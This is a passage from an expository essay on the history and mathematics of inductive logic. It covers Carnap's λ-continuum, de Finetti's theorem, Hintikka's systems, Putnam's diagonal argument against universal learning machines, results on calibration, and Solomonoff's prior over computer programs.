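In 1950, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, Carnap required the primitive predicates to be sufficient to express every qualitative property of the individuals. By 1963 he had replaced this with a requirement that adding new families of predicates leave existing degrees of confirmation unchanged. Imre Lakatos called the new requirement the minimal language requirement, since the answer then depends only on the smallest language that can express the question.

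However, a fixed λ can make a probability too high after a single observation. With ten predicates there are 1,024 kinds, so two imaginary marbles spread over all of them amount to about 0.002 of a marble each. If someone has seen only one marble, which was black, and learns that the next one matches it in all nine other respects, the probability that it is also black is 0.998. Under c* it would be 2/3. So a fixed λ makes the probability rise much too fast when people know a lot about the next marble, whereas c* makes it rise too slowly when they know nothing else about it. Neither choice helps with "grue", because the green and grue vocabularies have the same number of kinds and can use the same λ.

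### What the family takes for granted

Bruno de Finetti proved a theorem around 1930 that shows what kind of world these rules suit. Suppose someone's probabilities for an endless sequence of marbles are exchangeable. Then they are exactly the probabilities of a person who thinks that each marble has the same unknown chance p of being black, independently of the others, and who spreads belief over the possible values of p. The probability of any particular sequence with s black marbles and n − s others is the average of

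p^s (1 − p)^(n − s)

over all values of p, weighted by how strongly the person believes in each.

A person whose probabilities are exchangeable need not believe that such a chance exists. De Finetti did not, and for him the theorem explained why people who have only degrees of belief can talk as if there were one. But the person must still predict as though the marbles came from independent draws with fixed chances, and so cannot learn patterns in the order, such as that of Goodman's machine, which tossed up a red ball every third time.

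Exchangeability does not restrict how belief is spread over p. Johnson's postulate (or linearity, when there are only two kinds) restricts it to the symmetric Dirichlet distributions, which statisticians already used, and λ selects one of them. For two kinds, the density at p is proportional to [p(1 − p)]^(λ/2 − 1). It is flat when λ = 2, which was Laplace's assumption. A larger λ concentrates belief around p = 1/2, and a smaller λ concentrates it near 0 and 1. A person with λ = 10 starts out with a probability of 0.47 that p lies between 0.4 and 0.6, compared with 0.20 for a person with λ = 2. The person with λ = 10 learns more slowly because they start out more confident that the two kinds are about equally common.

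De Finetti and Carnap used the same mathematics but disagreed about whether rationality requires exchangeability, the symmetry condition. For de Finetti, it was an opinion someone might hold about certain data. Carnap wrote in 1971 that those who study credence, his term for people's actual degrees of belief, were right to restrict symmetry to special cases. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he required it only of credibility, the rational starting point before any evidence. His position is reasonable if nobody knows anything that distinguishes one individual from another. It is harder to defend for observations that arrive in a known order, and Carnap himself exempted languages in which the names of individuals mark positions in a series.

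### The best λ depends on the world

Carnap also worked out which λ would give the most accurate estimates. He could use the same formula to make estimates because he regarded an everyday probability as an estimate of a frequency. *Carnap's Thought on Inductive Logic* explains that when people say a baseball batter has a 0.3 probability of a hit, for example, they are estimating how often the batter gets a hit.

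Suppose that the kinds have true frequencies r_1 to r_k and that people make n independent draws. Their estimate for kind i is wrong for two reasons. The sample may be unrepresentative, and the imaginary marbles pull the estimate towards 1/k. Squaring the errors, averaging over all possible samples and adding up over the kinds gives

[n(1 − R) + λ²(R − 1/k)] / (n + λ)²,

where R is the sum of the squares of the true frequencies. Carnap used R as a measure of how orderly a world is. It is 1 if everything is of one kind, and 1/k if all kinds are equally common. The error is smallest when

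λ = (1 − R) / (R − 1/k).

The sample size cancels, so the same λ is best for ten draws and for a thousand. If the true frequencies are 0.9 and 0.1, R is 0.82 and the best λ is about 0.56. If they are 0.6 and 0.4, R is 0.52 and the best λ is 24. Carnap's favourite, λ = 2, is best when the frequencies are about 0.79 and 0.21.

The next table gives the typical error (root mean squared error) in the estimated frequency of black marbles after ten draws.

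| λ | True frequencies 0.9 and 0.1 | True frequencies 0.6 and 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.095 | 0.155 |
| 0.56 | 0.092 | 0.147 |
| 2 | 0.103 | 0.130 |
| 24 | 0.284 | 0.084 |

Someone who picks λ = 24 does very well in the mixed world and very badly in the orderly one. To choose the best value, people would need to know R, which logic can't supply because it depends on the frequencies they are trying to estimate. In a completely uniform world, λ = 0 is best, and in a perfectly even one, no finite λ does as well as c†, which ignores the evidence. But λ = 2 is never far off in either of the table's two worlds, so someone who fears large errors might choose it.

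The choice of λ matters less when the sample is large. After 900 black marbles in 1,000, λ = 2 gives 0.899 and λ = 10 gives 0.896. But for a sample of any size, some λ is large enough to keep the estimate near 1/2.

### Looking for a reason to choose

In 1952 Carnap treated the choice of λ as a practical one. He called an inductive method an instrument for forming a picture of the world, and wrote that a person may change it "just as he changes a saw or an automobile". If a method's predictions have been disappointing, the person can look for a better one.

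The trouble with this comparison is that it relies on the past being a guide to the future, and λ was supposed to determine how far it is. A driver who replaces an unreliable car expects it to keep breaking down, and someone who gives up λ = 24 after a run of bad predictions likewise expects it to keep predicting badly. Colin Howson and Peter Urbach made a similar objection in 1989, arguing that if experience decides whether a method is adequate, the standard for judging it by experience needs its own justification.

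Carnap later retreated from the comparison. He still allowed people to choose a method based on their experience, but by 1963 he considered this inferior to a principled choice that follows from a prior choice of framework. In 1957 he had also adopted Herbert Feigl's distinction between validating a method, which would mean proving that it must succeed, and vindicating it, which means showing that it has better prospects than its rivals of reaching a given goal. But even a vindication can achieve little here because, according to the optimal-λ formula, the method with the best prospects differs from world to world.

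Lewis tried to narrow the choice by using each method to estimate its own accuracy and that of its rivals. He called a method immodest if, by its own estimates, no rival is more accurate. Failing this test is a serious defect, because anyone who trusts such a method's estimates should switch to another method. Lewis compared it to a consumer magazine that recommends a different consumer magazine. Using Carnap's measure of error, he proved that exactly one λ passes for any given sample. But when the sample is empty or contains only one kind, that λ is 0, so a person who has seen one black marble should be certain that the next is black. Lewis thought this plainly unreasonable and preferred to give up the measure of error.

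Others doubted the result itself. According to Holm (2009), in *Constructive Perspectives on Inductive Logic*, Stephen Spielman found in 1972 that all the methods are immodest, and Paul Horwich later claimed to prove this without Lewis's approximations. If they are right, the test does not rule out any of the methods.

Another option is to treat λ as unknown. Someone who can't decide between 2 and 24 could give each a probability of 1/2 and let the evidence shift weight toward the value that predicts better. Holm shows that this is equivalent to conditioning a single prior, the average of the two, so the result still depends on weights chosen before seeing any evidence. Such mixtures can still be useful, and Good recommended them because they often represented people's initial beliefs better than any single λ. Holm preferred to adjust λ directly as the sample turned out more or less uniform,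 which means giving up conditioning as the only way to learn.

### Universal laws

For every positive λ, a law about infinitely many individuals has probability zero. Under c* with two kinds, for example, the probability before any evidence that the first n ravens are all black is 1/(n + 1). This falls towards zero as n grows, and the law that all ravens are black can't be more probable than any of these finite claims.

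Li, in *How to confirm "all ravens are black"?*, gives a proof for the whole family. After n individuals that all obey the law, the probability that the next one breaks it is at least (λ/k)/(n + λ). These probabilities shrink as n grows, but so slowly that their sum is infinite, so the probability of never meeting an exception is zero. De Finetti's theorem also gives this result, because the law has positive probability only if the prior assigns positive probability to exactly p = 1, and a smooth prior density assigns none to that point.

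Evidence can't change this, because conditioning never raises a probability of zero. After a million black ravens, c* gives a probability of 0.999999 that the next one is black, but only about 1/2 that the next million all are, and still zero that all ravens are. Within the family, only λ = 0 gives the law a positive probability, because it assumes from the start that all individuals are alike.

Carnap responded with instance confirmation, which measures how well the evidence supports a law by the probability that the next individual will conform to it. Keynes had similarly said in 1921 that "all A are B" should be read as "any given A is probably B." This is often enough for someone deciding what to do next, since nobody has to act on infinitely many individuals at once.

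It is much less convincing as an account of laws. If one of the million ravens had been white, the law would be false, but its instance confirmation under c* would be 0.999998, almost as high as before. Physicists would react very differently to a single clear exception to the conservation of energy. They treat a law as true or false, and they would want a theory of confirmation to do the same.

In the 1960s the Finnish philosopher Jaakko Hintikka gave laws a positive probability by changing the prior so that it first divides belief over which kinds exist, and only then over how common each one is. With two kinds there are three possibilities: everything is black, nothing is black, or both kinds exist. An extra parameter, α (alpha), sets their initial probabilities. If c* governs how common the kinds are when both exist, these probabilities are in the proportion 1 to 1 to α + 1, so a larger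 α makes each of the two uniform worlds less probable at the start.

When α is 0, each possibility has a probability of 1/3. After n black individuals and no others, the probability that everything is black is (n + 1)/(n + 2), or 0.92 after ten. In general it is

(n + 1) / (n + α + 2),

so α is the number of black individuals in a row that it takes to make the law as probable as not. As α grows without limit, the law's probability goes to zero and Hintikka's system turns back into Carnap's.

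Hintikka had to weaken Johnson's postulate to get this result. In his systems the probability of a kind may also depend on how many kinds remain unobserved, which answers part of Good's objection. His work shows that the zero probability came from Carnap's particular assumptions and that inductive logic can avoid it. But α has the same weakness as λ. It expresses how strongly someone expects the world to obey laws before observing it, and no logical principle fixes its value. A person whose primitive predicate is "grue" can use the same α and become just as confident that all emeralds are grue.

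A rule that gives up Johnson's postulate may also violate the other assumptions. Li suggests squaring the observed counts in Carnap's formula, which makes learning fast enough to give laws a positive probability. The new rule violates exchangeability, although Li says it keeps it. With two colours and λ = 2, it gives the sequence red, red, green a probability of 1/18, but red, green, red a probability of 1/12.

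### The Basic System and later inductive logic

Carnap's last system, the "Basic System", appeared in 1971 and 1980 and uses widths and distances for properties such as colours. The widths γ_i replace the equal starting values 1/k, so the formula becomes (n_i + λγ_i)/(n + λ). Huttegger (2016) calls this system the mature form of Carnap's logic and contrasts it with Carnap's early work, which treated symmetries as requirements of rationality.

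The distances add a number for how similar each pair of properties is, so a dark blue marble can count in favour of light blue more than in favour of yellow. Johnson's postulate excludes this, because under it a dark blue marble and a red one have the same effect on the probability of light blue. Arguments by analogy are common in science, so the change is an improvement. But the system has far more parameters than the λ-continuum, since ten colours have 45 pairs.

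Critics took this growth as a sign of failure. Lakatos argued in 1968 that the program was degenerating because Carnap had set out to explain how evidence supports scientific theories and ended up solving technical problems of his own making about the next individual in a sample. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that the project "falls apart" because no relation between evidence and hypothesis is uniquely rational, and that a collection of methods with an adjustable λ is not a logic.

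Maher (2010) defended Carnap's inductive logic in *Explication of Inductive Probability*, concluding that most of the common criticisms were spurious and the rest were not fundamental. Zabell valued Johnson's theorem for its importance to Bayesian statistics, whether or not the search for a single logic succeeded. Statisticians still build on the theorem. *On Johnson's "sufficientness" postulates for features-sampling models* (2021) reviews versions of the postulate for populations with an unlimited number of species, a setting close to the butterfly problem that Good raised.

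The critics are right that Carnap did not achieve his larger ambition, because each new parameter leaves open a choice he had once hoped logic would determine. But they undervalue the theorems. Before Johnson and Carnap, people who used Laplace's rule could say little about what it assumed. The theorems let users of the rule list its assumptions, see which one fails for butterflies or for a repeating pattern, and change that one.

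Jeff Paris, Alena Vencovská and other researchers in pure inductive logic now work in this spirit. They study which principles a rational prior might satisfy and prove which are compatible, without asking what the predicates stand for. They have extended the subject from simple properties to relations such as "is heavier than", for which Carnap never worked out c* in detail. Some of their results make the choice of a prior seem even more open than it did in Carnap's work. For example, Carnap held that seeing a black marble should never make another black marble less probable. Suppose this principle also covers partial descriptions, and the prior treats all individuals and all kinds alike and rules nothing out. The priors that meet these conditions form a family quite different from the λ-continuum. In that family, one unknown kind is more common than the rest, all the others are equally common,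 and even endless evidence need not bring the predictions into line with the observed frequencies.

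## Putnam's proof against a universal learning machine

No rule in the λ-continuum can learn that a lamp alternates between green and red, because all these rules ignore the order of the flashes. Someone could write a better rule that detects alternation, then improve it again when it missed some other pattern. Putnam proved that every computable rule misses some computable pattern, so these improvements would never be complete.

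Putnam wrote his essay in the mid-1950s, and it was published in 1963 in the Library of Living Philosophers' *Rudolf Carnap*, a collection of essays on Carnap with Carnap's replies. He thought the proof was a reason for Carnap to give up his program. In a radio talk published the same year, he argued that if there were one correct degree of confirmation, a computer that used it to make predictions would be the cleverest possible learning machine, and that the proof showed no such machine could exist.

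### Learning and computability

If 0 stands for a green flash and 1 for a red one, the lamp's history is a string of symbols. Putnam set two conditions for a method that predicts each symbol from the earlier ones. The learning condition is that if the lamp follows a computable pattern, from some point on the method always gives the actual next symbol a probability above 1/2. The computability condition, in the simple form that later writers use, is that a machine can calculate the method's probabilities.

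The learning condition doesn't limit how long learning may take. Many later versions are stronger and require the probabilities to approach 1. Putnam justified the condition by arguing that scientists' actual methods would eventually discover any computable pattern, so a formal reconstruction of those methods should too. He did not prove this strong claim about scientists.

His reason for the computability condition was that a method nobody can carry out is "of no use to anybody". According to the widely accepted Church–Turing thesis, a Turing machine can do anything a person can do by following explicit instructions. The thesis does not cover methods that consult something in the world. Sterkenburg gives the example of Paul, an octopus who picked the winners of football matches in 2010 by choosing between two food containers, and asks whether Paul was a computable method.

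### How to defeat any computable rule

We can build a string against any computable method, one symbol at a time. We calculate the probability that the method gives to 0 at the first position, and write 0 if it is at most 1/2 and 1 otherwise. We then show the method this symbol, calculate its forecast for the second position, choose the second symbol in the same way, and so on forever.

The method gave each symbol a probability of at most 1/2 just before it appeared, so the method fails the learning condition on this string. Yet the string is computable, because a machine can find any symbol by running the method up to that point. So no method can meet both conditions. This is a diagonal argument, a proof that uses a given rule to build a case on which that rule must fail. Putnam modelled his more complicated version on Kurt Gödel's work in logic. Sentences that refer to their own probability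 cause similar trouble for logical induction.

Once someone has chosen the forecasting method, the whole string is determined, so the world does not have to react to the forecasts. A lamp could follow the string without any connection to the forecaster.

Here is the construction for Laplace's rule, which is c* with two kinds:

| Symbols so far | Probability of 0 | Next symbol | Probability the rule gave that symbol |
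|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 2/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 0, 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 3/5 | 1 | 2/5 |
| 0, 1, 0, 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 | 4/7 | 1 | 3/7 |

The string continues as 0, 1, 0, 1 forever. A child would see the pattern within a dozen flashes, but even after a million the rule never gives the right symbol a probability above 1/2. Every other positive, finite λ leads to the same string. Infinite λ does even worse. That rule, c†, always assigns probability 1/2 to each symbol, so the construction writes 0 every time, and c† fails to learn that the lamp is always green.

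Suppose we improve Laplace's rule by keeping separate counts of what has followed a 0 and what has followed a 1. The improved rule soon learns to predict alternating 0s and 1s. The construction defeats this rule with a string that starts 0, 0, 1 and then repeats 0, 0, 1, 1 forever. A rule that looks back two places can learn that pattern too, but another string defeats it.

Simple rules therefore fail on simple patterns. The pattern that defeats a very sophisticated rule may be much harder to describe, since the only obvious way to generate it is to run the rule and do the opposite of what it predicts. The proof shows that every computable rule fails on some pattern, but not that anyone is likely to encounter such a pattern.

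A machine that can calculate a probability to any desired accuracy still can't always determine whether that probability is exactly 1/2. The construction can instead use estimates accurate to within 0.05. The method then never gives the right symbol a probability above 0.55, so these probabilities still do not approach 1.

The same string also rules out the weaker goal of never doing much worse than any other method. The machine that builds the string can also be used to forecast it, and its forecasts are always right. Sterkenburg measures the difference by logarithmic loss, which is larger the less probability a forecaster gave to the symbol that occurred. With logarithms to base 2, a forecaster loses one point for giving that symbol probability 1/2 and none for giving it probability 1. After a thousand symbols, the method has lost at least a thousand points and the machine none.

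### Putnam's weaker form of the computability condition

Putnam required less than full computability. Suppose the lamp has produced some string and shows only red from then on. This pattern is computable, so a method that meets the learning condition must eventually expect red. Putnam required only that one can compute a number of red flashes after which the method gives the next red flash a probability above 1/2.

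A method can meet this requirement even if nobody can calculate its probabilities. A program might produce only lower bounds for the probability of red, which rise towards the true value without ever showing how close they are. The program can try longer and longer runs of red, keep improving the bound for each run, and stop as soon as one of the bounds passes 1/2. That run is long enough, though the exact probability of red after it may remain unknown.

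The proof needs only a small change. We compute how many more reds it takes for the method to give another red a probability above 1/2, write a 1 for each, then write a 0 and repeat. The string is computable, and the method gives every 0 in it a probability below 1/2. Since the 0s never stop, the method never settles on the right predictions. For Laplace's rule, one red is enough each time, so the string alternates again (1, 0, 1, 0 and so on).

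The weaker condition matters because Carnap had said in 1950 that c is not computable in general. Inductive logic contains deductive logic, and in a rich language no procedure can decide in every case whether one sentence follows from another. But c* is computable for languages with only simple properties, such as the one that describes the lamp.

### Prediction by way of theories

Putnam blamed the failure on Carnap's attempt to go directly from observations to predictions, without theories in between. He found it implausible that any rule could do this. If one existed, he wrote, "Science could in principle be done by a moron (or an electronic computer)."

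His alternative was a version of the hypothetico-deductive method, in which scientists propose hypotheses and test their consequences. People propose laws from time to time, and each new law goes to the end of a list. The method always predicts with the earliest law on the list that still fits all the data. Suppose the lamp alternates, starting with green, and the list has three laws:

1. Every flash is green.
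2. The prime-numbered flashes are red and the rest are green.
3. The flashes alternate, starting with green.

The second flash is red, which eliminates "every flash is green". The third flash is green, which eliminates the law about primes, since 3 is prime. The method then adopts alternation, and no later flash eliminates it.

This method works for any true computable law that someone proposes, because only finitely many laws stand ahead of it on the list, and each either fails at some point or keeps making correct predictions forever. Putnam also sketched a version for laws that give only probabilities. This version drops a law when the data become too improbable under that law, and can readopt it later. The probability that the method will keep a true law after accepting it then approaches 1.

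The proof does not apply to this method, because the method makes no forecasts on its own. To build a string that defeats it, a machine would have to calculate the next forecast, which depends on what people will have proposed by then.

Putnam saw that if the list is part of the method and a machine can print it, the method is an ordinary computable rule and some computable pattern defeats it. A list of all computable patterns would solve the problem, but no machine can print one. Given any printed list, a machine can take the first symbol of the first pattern, the second symbol of the second, and so on, and change each of them. The result is a computable pattern that differs from every pattern on the list.

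So Putnam's method gets its advantage from the people who propose the laws. The philosophers Kevin Kelly, Cory Juhl and Clark Glymour asked in 1994 why Putnam should allow his own method this outside help and deny it to Carnap's. Sterkenburg takes the objection further in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*. A Bayesian can also start from a list of laws, give each a prior probability, and let conditioning shift belief towards the true one. For any computable pattern, some version of this procedure learns it, as does some version of Putnam's. Once the list is fixed, each procedure misses some computable pattern. Putnam had left the list open for his own method but compared it with a fully specified version of Carnap's.

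In the standard Bayesian procedure, people must choose which laws to consider before any data arrive, whereas scientists often think of a new law because the old ones have failed. Someone could add steps for inventing new laws when predictions go badly, but if those steps follow a fixed program, the whole procedure is again a single computable rule.

Sterkenburg concludes from Putnam's proof that either there are computable patterns that science can never discover, or science does something that no machine can compute. He finds both options dubious, but the first is much easier to accept. Scientists have limited time and memory, and nobody has shown that they would find every computable pattern even with unlimited amounts of both.

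### Carnap's replies

Carnap first answered that his published systems do not assume that individuals come in any order, so Putnam's difficulties do not arise for them. c* cannot express "every second flash", which explains why it fails on the alternating lamp. But this does not answer Putnam's objection, because a theory of induction has to deal with order, as Goodman's ball-tossing machine had already shown. Carnap agreed, and planned to use a language in which the names of individuals mark their positions. For such a language, it is fair to complain, as Putnam did, that a system should be able to learn that position matters.

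Carnap next replied that inductive logic need only consider laws of finite span, in which each symbol depends only on a fixed number of symbols immediately before it. This excludes Putnam's main example, the law that the prime-numbered places are red, which Carnap said no physicist would seriously consider. Carnap's first reply to Goodman had excluded "grue" on similar grounds. Putnam thought that existing scientific methods could establish the prime-number law, and he seems to be right. If someone wired the lamp to a computer that tested for primes, people who knew some arithmetic could work out the pattern.

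But the alternating pattern is one of the simplest laws of finite span, because each symbol is the opposite of the one before. The repeating pattern 0, 0, 1, 1 is another such law, because each symbol is the opposite of the one two places back. Carnap's whole λ-continuum therefore fails the standard he proposed in its defence.

The restriction does help him in another way, because it makes the learning condition achievable. There are 4 possible laws that look back one place, 16 that look back two and 256 that look back three, so a machine can list all the finite-span laws in order of how far back they look. Putnam's own method, applied to this list, is a computable rule that eventually predicts every finite-span pattern correctly. Some computable pattern still defeats the rule, but Carnap could ignore it because it does not have finite span. A computable inductive logic for these laws is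 therefore possible, although it would have to give up the symmetry that Carnap had found compelling. It would also depend on a view about which laws physicists take seriously, and that view is not a matter of logic.

Carnap said he entirely agreed with Putnam on the need for theories. He had so far worked only with simple languages for describing observations, and a theoretical language would require a new inductive logic. Putnam himself had worked on this kind of extension in *A Definition of Degree of Confirmation for Very Rich Languages*, which took up the common complaint that Carnap had defined degree of confirmation only for over-simplified languages. But the proof applies to richer languages too, because if the new logic gives a computable probability for the next observation, a machine can build a string that defeats it, even if the calculation involves theoretical terms such as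 "electron" and "field".

Carnap also rejected the learning condition. He said that Putnam had shown only that two plausible-looking requirements are incompatible, and he found the computability condition more plausible. Putnam had suggested that a refined version of his method would prefer simpler laws. To argue against the learning condition, Carnap described a case in which a true law always loses to a simpler one that fits the data equally well. For example, someone might count every law with only finitely many red flashes as simpler than alternation. However long the lamp has alternated, the law "these flashes, then green for ever" fits the data and ranks as simpler, so this person never accepts alternation.

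As Sterkenburg points out, prior probabilities can't express a ranking like this one. If alternation has a prior probability of 1/1,000, at most 999 other laws can be as probable, so only finitely many laws can rank ahead of it. Carnap's example is therefore a weak reason for a Bayesian to drop the learning condition. The proof itself is a better reason, since it makes little sense to criticise a computable method for failing a condition that no computable method can meet. Solomonoff later kept the learning condition and gave up full computability instead.

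### Oakes and Dawid on calibration

Statisticians reached a parallel result in the 1980s while studying weather forecasts. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, it rains in the long run on 30 per cent of the days to which they gave a 30 per cent chance of rain. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), Dawid proved that a coherent Bayesian, whatever the prior, expects to be well calibrated.

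This test is too easy. On the alternating lamp, Laplace's rule gives red a probability close to 1/2 every time, and half the flashes are red, so the rule passes without having learned anything. A stricter version also requires forecasts to match frequencies within any series of occasions that a computable rule picks out without using their outcomes. Laplace's rule fails this version on the even-numbered flashes, which are all red.

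Dawid thought it doubtful, but not impossible, that a single method might be well calibrated on every sequence. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, proved that it is impossible, using the same kind of sequence as Putnam. A forecaster is not well calibrated if it rains every time the forecast chance of rain is 50 per cent or less, and never when it is higher.

This doesn't contradict Dawid's theorem. The forecaster gave each day's weather at most an even chance, so the whole sequence has probability zero under the forecaster's prior. But the sequence is possible, and a Bayesian who observed it would go on expecting good calibration despite a terrible record. Dawid thought his theorem had destructive implications for the theory of coherence.

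In "The Impossibility of Inductive Inference", a comment on Oakes's paper, Dawid noted that Oakes's argument resembles Putnam's. He added that no computable method can be well calibrated on every sequence for which some computable method is. Van Fraassen later used this against Reichenbach's hope that induction would succeed if any method could.

### Formal learning theory

Putnam's argument also helped start formal learning theory, the mathematical study of what a learner can work out in the long run. E. Mark Gold developed it in the 1960s, partly to study how anyone could learn a language from examples, and Kelly and Glymour later applied it to the philosophy of science. Since no computable method can learn every computable pattern, researchers ask which collections of patterns a single method can learn.

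For predicting the next symbol, suppose "learning" means that the probabilities of the right symbols approach 1. Then a computable method can learn every pattern in a collection if, and only if, a machine can print a list that includes them all. Given such a list, Putnam's rival method can learn them. To prove the converse, take any computable method and extend every finite string forever, each time adding the symbol to which the method gives the higher probability, as estimated to within 0.05. This produces a list of computable patterns that includes every pattern the method can learn, because from some point on such a pattern always continues with the symbol that has the higher estimate.

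Putnam was therefore right that prediction depends on hypotheses, but wrong to think that Carnap's functions don't depend on them. Every computable method has a list of this kind, even if its inventor never thought about laws. Laplace's rule can learn exactly those patterns in which every flash has the same colour from some point on.

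## Solomonoff's prior over computer programs

Ray Solomonoff arrived at the University of Chicago in 1946 on a grant for war veterans, already hoping to find a general method that scientists could use to discover any truth. Carnap taught him philosophy and probability there, according to *Ray Solomonoff and The New Probability* (2026), by his widow, Grace Solomonoff. In March 1951 Carnap wrote four pages of notes headed "R.J. Solomonoff". Sterkenburg describes them as mostly calculations on a measure function defined with entropy, Claude Shannon's measure of information. He knows of no other place where Carnap mentions Solomonoff and has found no evidence that Carnap read Solomonoff's later work.

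Shannon's theory had led Solomonoff to what he called the information packing problem, the problem of finding the fewest bits that can store a given body of data. In Shannon's theory, less probable messages take more bits, so anyone who knew the shortest way to store each message could work out its probability. But a code can store any message in a single bit if its designer lets "1" stand for that message, so Solomonoff needed a code that nobody had tailored to the data. He found one in Turing machines, which he learned about from Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy in the 1950s. An input that makes a universal machine print a string is a description of that string, and a single machine provides descriptions of all strings.

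Solomonoff stated the aim of his 1964 paper in Carnap's notation. Given a long sequence T, he wrote, "we want c(a, T)", the degree of confirmation that the symbols a will come next. He also required the sequence to contain all the information anyone wanted to use, which Sterkenburg compares to Carnap's requirement of total evidence.

In a 1997 memoir, Solomonoff wrote that he liked Carnap's way of going straight from data to probabilities but had wanted to fix two problems. Carnap's prior "depended very much on just what language was used", and enlarging the language made the predictions depend less and less on the data. (This is why three black marbles were almost worthless as evidence in a language with ten predicates.) According to Solomonoff, Carnap admitted these problems but expected someone to solve them. Solomonoff said his own prior did so. Sterkenburg finds this too optimistic,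 because somebody must still decide how to turn observations into symbols.

### Random input to a universal machine

Suppose we toss a fair coin again and again and feed the results, as 0s and 1s, to a universal machine. The machine reads its input one bit at a time and prints symbols from left to right, never erasing any. Solomonoff's prior probability for a string x, written M(x), is the chance that the output begins with x.

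To calculate it, we need the minimal programs for x. These are the inputs that make the machine print x, possibly followed by more, but no longer do so if we remove their last bit. The tosses begin with a particular program of ℓ bits with probability 2^(−ℓ), so

M(x) = the sum of 2^(−ℓ(p)) over all minimal programs p for x.

A program of three bits adds 1/8 to the sum, and a program of 30 bits adds less than a billionth. A string is therefore probable if it has a short program or a great many longer ones.

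A toy machine with only three kinds of program is far from universal, but it makes the sum easy to work out.

| Input begins with | Output | Chance of this beginning |
|---|---|---|
| 001 | 1s for ever | 1/8 |
| 00001 | 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on for ever | 1/32 |
| 01 | A copy of the rest of the input | 1/4 |
| Anything else | Nothing | 19/32 |

The string 11 has two minimal programs on this machine, 001 and 0111. The second is a copy instruction followed by the two 1s. So M(11) is 1/8 + 1/16, or 3/16.

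If a machine only copied its input, every string of n bits would have exactly one minimal program, also n bits long, and a probability of 2^(−n). This is c†, the even prior, under which past observations don't change predictions about future ones. Solomonoff applied this even prior to programs instead of data.

This makes learning possible because the forecaster sees the output but not the input. The output is evidence about the coin tosses that the machine has already read, although it doesn't change the odds of any toss not yet read. After the toy machine prints ten 1s, the probability that its input began with 001 is 512/513, and if it did, the machine will keep printing 1s whatever the later tosses are.

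Sterkenburg proved that the coin does not have to be fair. A coin that lands heads 90 per cent of the time, for example, gives the same family of priors across all universal machines. Anyone who gets a prior from the biased coin and one machine can get the same prior from a fair coin and another machine. So the prior does not depend on a principle of indifference between programs, and the choice of machine, which Solomonoff's theory leaves open, matters much more.

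### Probabilities that do not add up to one

On the toy machine, M(1) is 9/32 and M(0) is 4/32. They add up to only 13/32, because most inputs make the machine print nothing. A universal machine has the same problem at every length, since some programs print a few symbols and then run for ever without printing another. M is therefore a semimeasure, which means that

M(x0) + M(x1) ≤ M(x),

where x0 is the string x followed by a 0. An ordinary probability measure would require the two sides to be equal. The missing probability is the chance that the output stops after x.

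Forecasts still come from conditioning. The probability that the next symbol is 1 is M(x1)/M(x), and anyone who knows that another symbol is coming can scale up the forecasts for 0 and 1 to sum to 1. Solomonoff acknowledged in the abstract of his 1964 paper that the paper contained few rigorous results. Leonid Levin made these definitions precise around 1970.

### What the toy prior learns

With the toy prior, the forecast after a run of 1s soon overtakes that of Laplace's rule.

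| 1s so far | Toy prior: probability of another 1 | Laplace's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| 2 | 0.833 | 0.750 |
| 5 | 0.971 | 0.857 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.917 |

After ten 1s, the probability that the next symbol is a 1 is exactly 1025/1026 under the prior over programs and 11/12 under Laplace's rule. The law that every symbol is a 1 starts with a probability of 1/8 under the prior over programs and rises to 0.998 after the ten 1s. Under Laplace's rule, its probability stays at zero however many 1s appear.

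The toy prior can also learn the alternating pattern, which no method in the λ-continuum can. After 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, it gives a probability of 0.996 to a 1, while Laplace's rule gives 1/2. It can do this because it violates symmetry, the condition that Carnap called compelling. It makes 1010 three times as probable as 1100, though both contain two 1s.

Giving up symmetry helps in predicting a lamp that flashes in a known order, but it is a drawback for a bag of marbles. Somebody has to list the marbles in some order, and two people who list the same marbles differently may get different forecasts for the next one, which could never happen with c*.

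### A mixture of hypotheses

A Bayesian can describe the toy prior without mentioning a machine. The forecaster gives a weight of 1/8 to the hypothesis "all 1s", 1/32 to "alternating" and 1/4 to "a fair coin". The prior probability of any string is the weighted average of its probabilities under these hypotheses. Statisticians call this a mixture.

Hutter (2006), in *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction*, writes the general form as

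ξ(x) = the sum of w(ν) × ν(x) over all hypotheses ν in a chosen class,

where ν(x) is the probability of x under ν, and the weights w(ν) are all positive and add up to at most 1. He sets w(ν) at 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program for ν. He sees two old ideas in this choice. Epicurus advised keeping every explanation that fits the facts, so no weight is zero, and Occam's razor favours simple explanations, so shorter programs have more weight.

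One model in Solomonoff's 1964 paper was a mixture of all computable probability measures. No machine can compute that mixture, so it does not belong to the class it averages. Levin widened the class to include every semimeasure whose values a program can approach from below, and mixtures over this wider class do belong to it. Sterkenburg reports that Wood and colleagues proved in 2013 that the set of these mixtures, taken over all permitted weights, is exactly the set of priors produced by feeding coin tosses to universal machines.

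The machine's output is fully determined by its input, so any randomness in the output comes from the coin tosses that supply the input. A program like the toy machine's copying instruction copies the remaining tosses to the output. A longer program can process the tosses so that the output contains 90 per cent 1s, or follows any other computable probabilities.

The most useful property of a mixture takes one line to prove. None of the terms in the sum is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any one of them:

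ξ(x) ≥ w(ν) × ν(x), for every string x and every ν in the class.

For each of its hypotheses, the mixture gives every string, however long, at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the hypothesis gives it. This property is called dominance.

Taking logarithms turns dominance into a limit on bad forecasts. In the logarithmic scoring used for Putnam's proof, the total loss on a string x is −log₂ of its prior probability, so

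loss of the mixture ≤ loss of ν + log₂(1/w(ν)).

In the toy mixture, "all 1s" has a weight of 1/8 and loses no points on an endless run of 1s, so the mixture loses at most three points in total on that run.

| Number of 1s | Total loss, toy mixture | Total loss, Laplace's rule | Total loss, c† |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 3.0 | 10.0 | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.0 | 19.9 | 1,000,000 |

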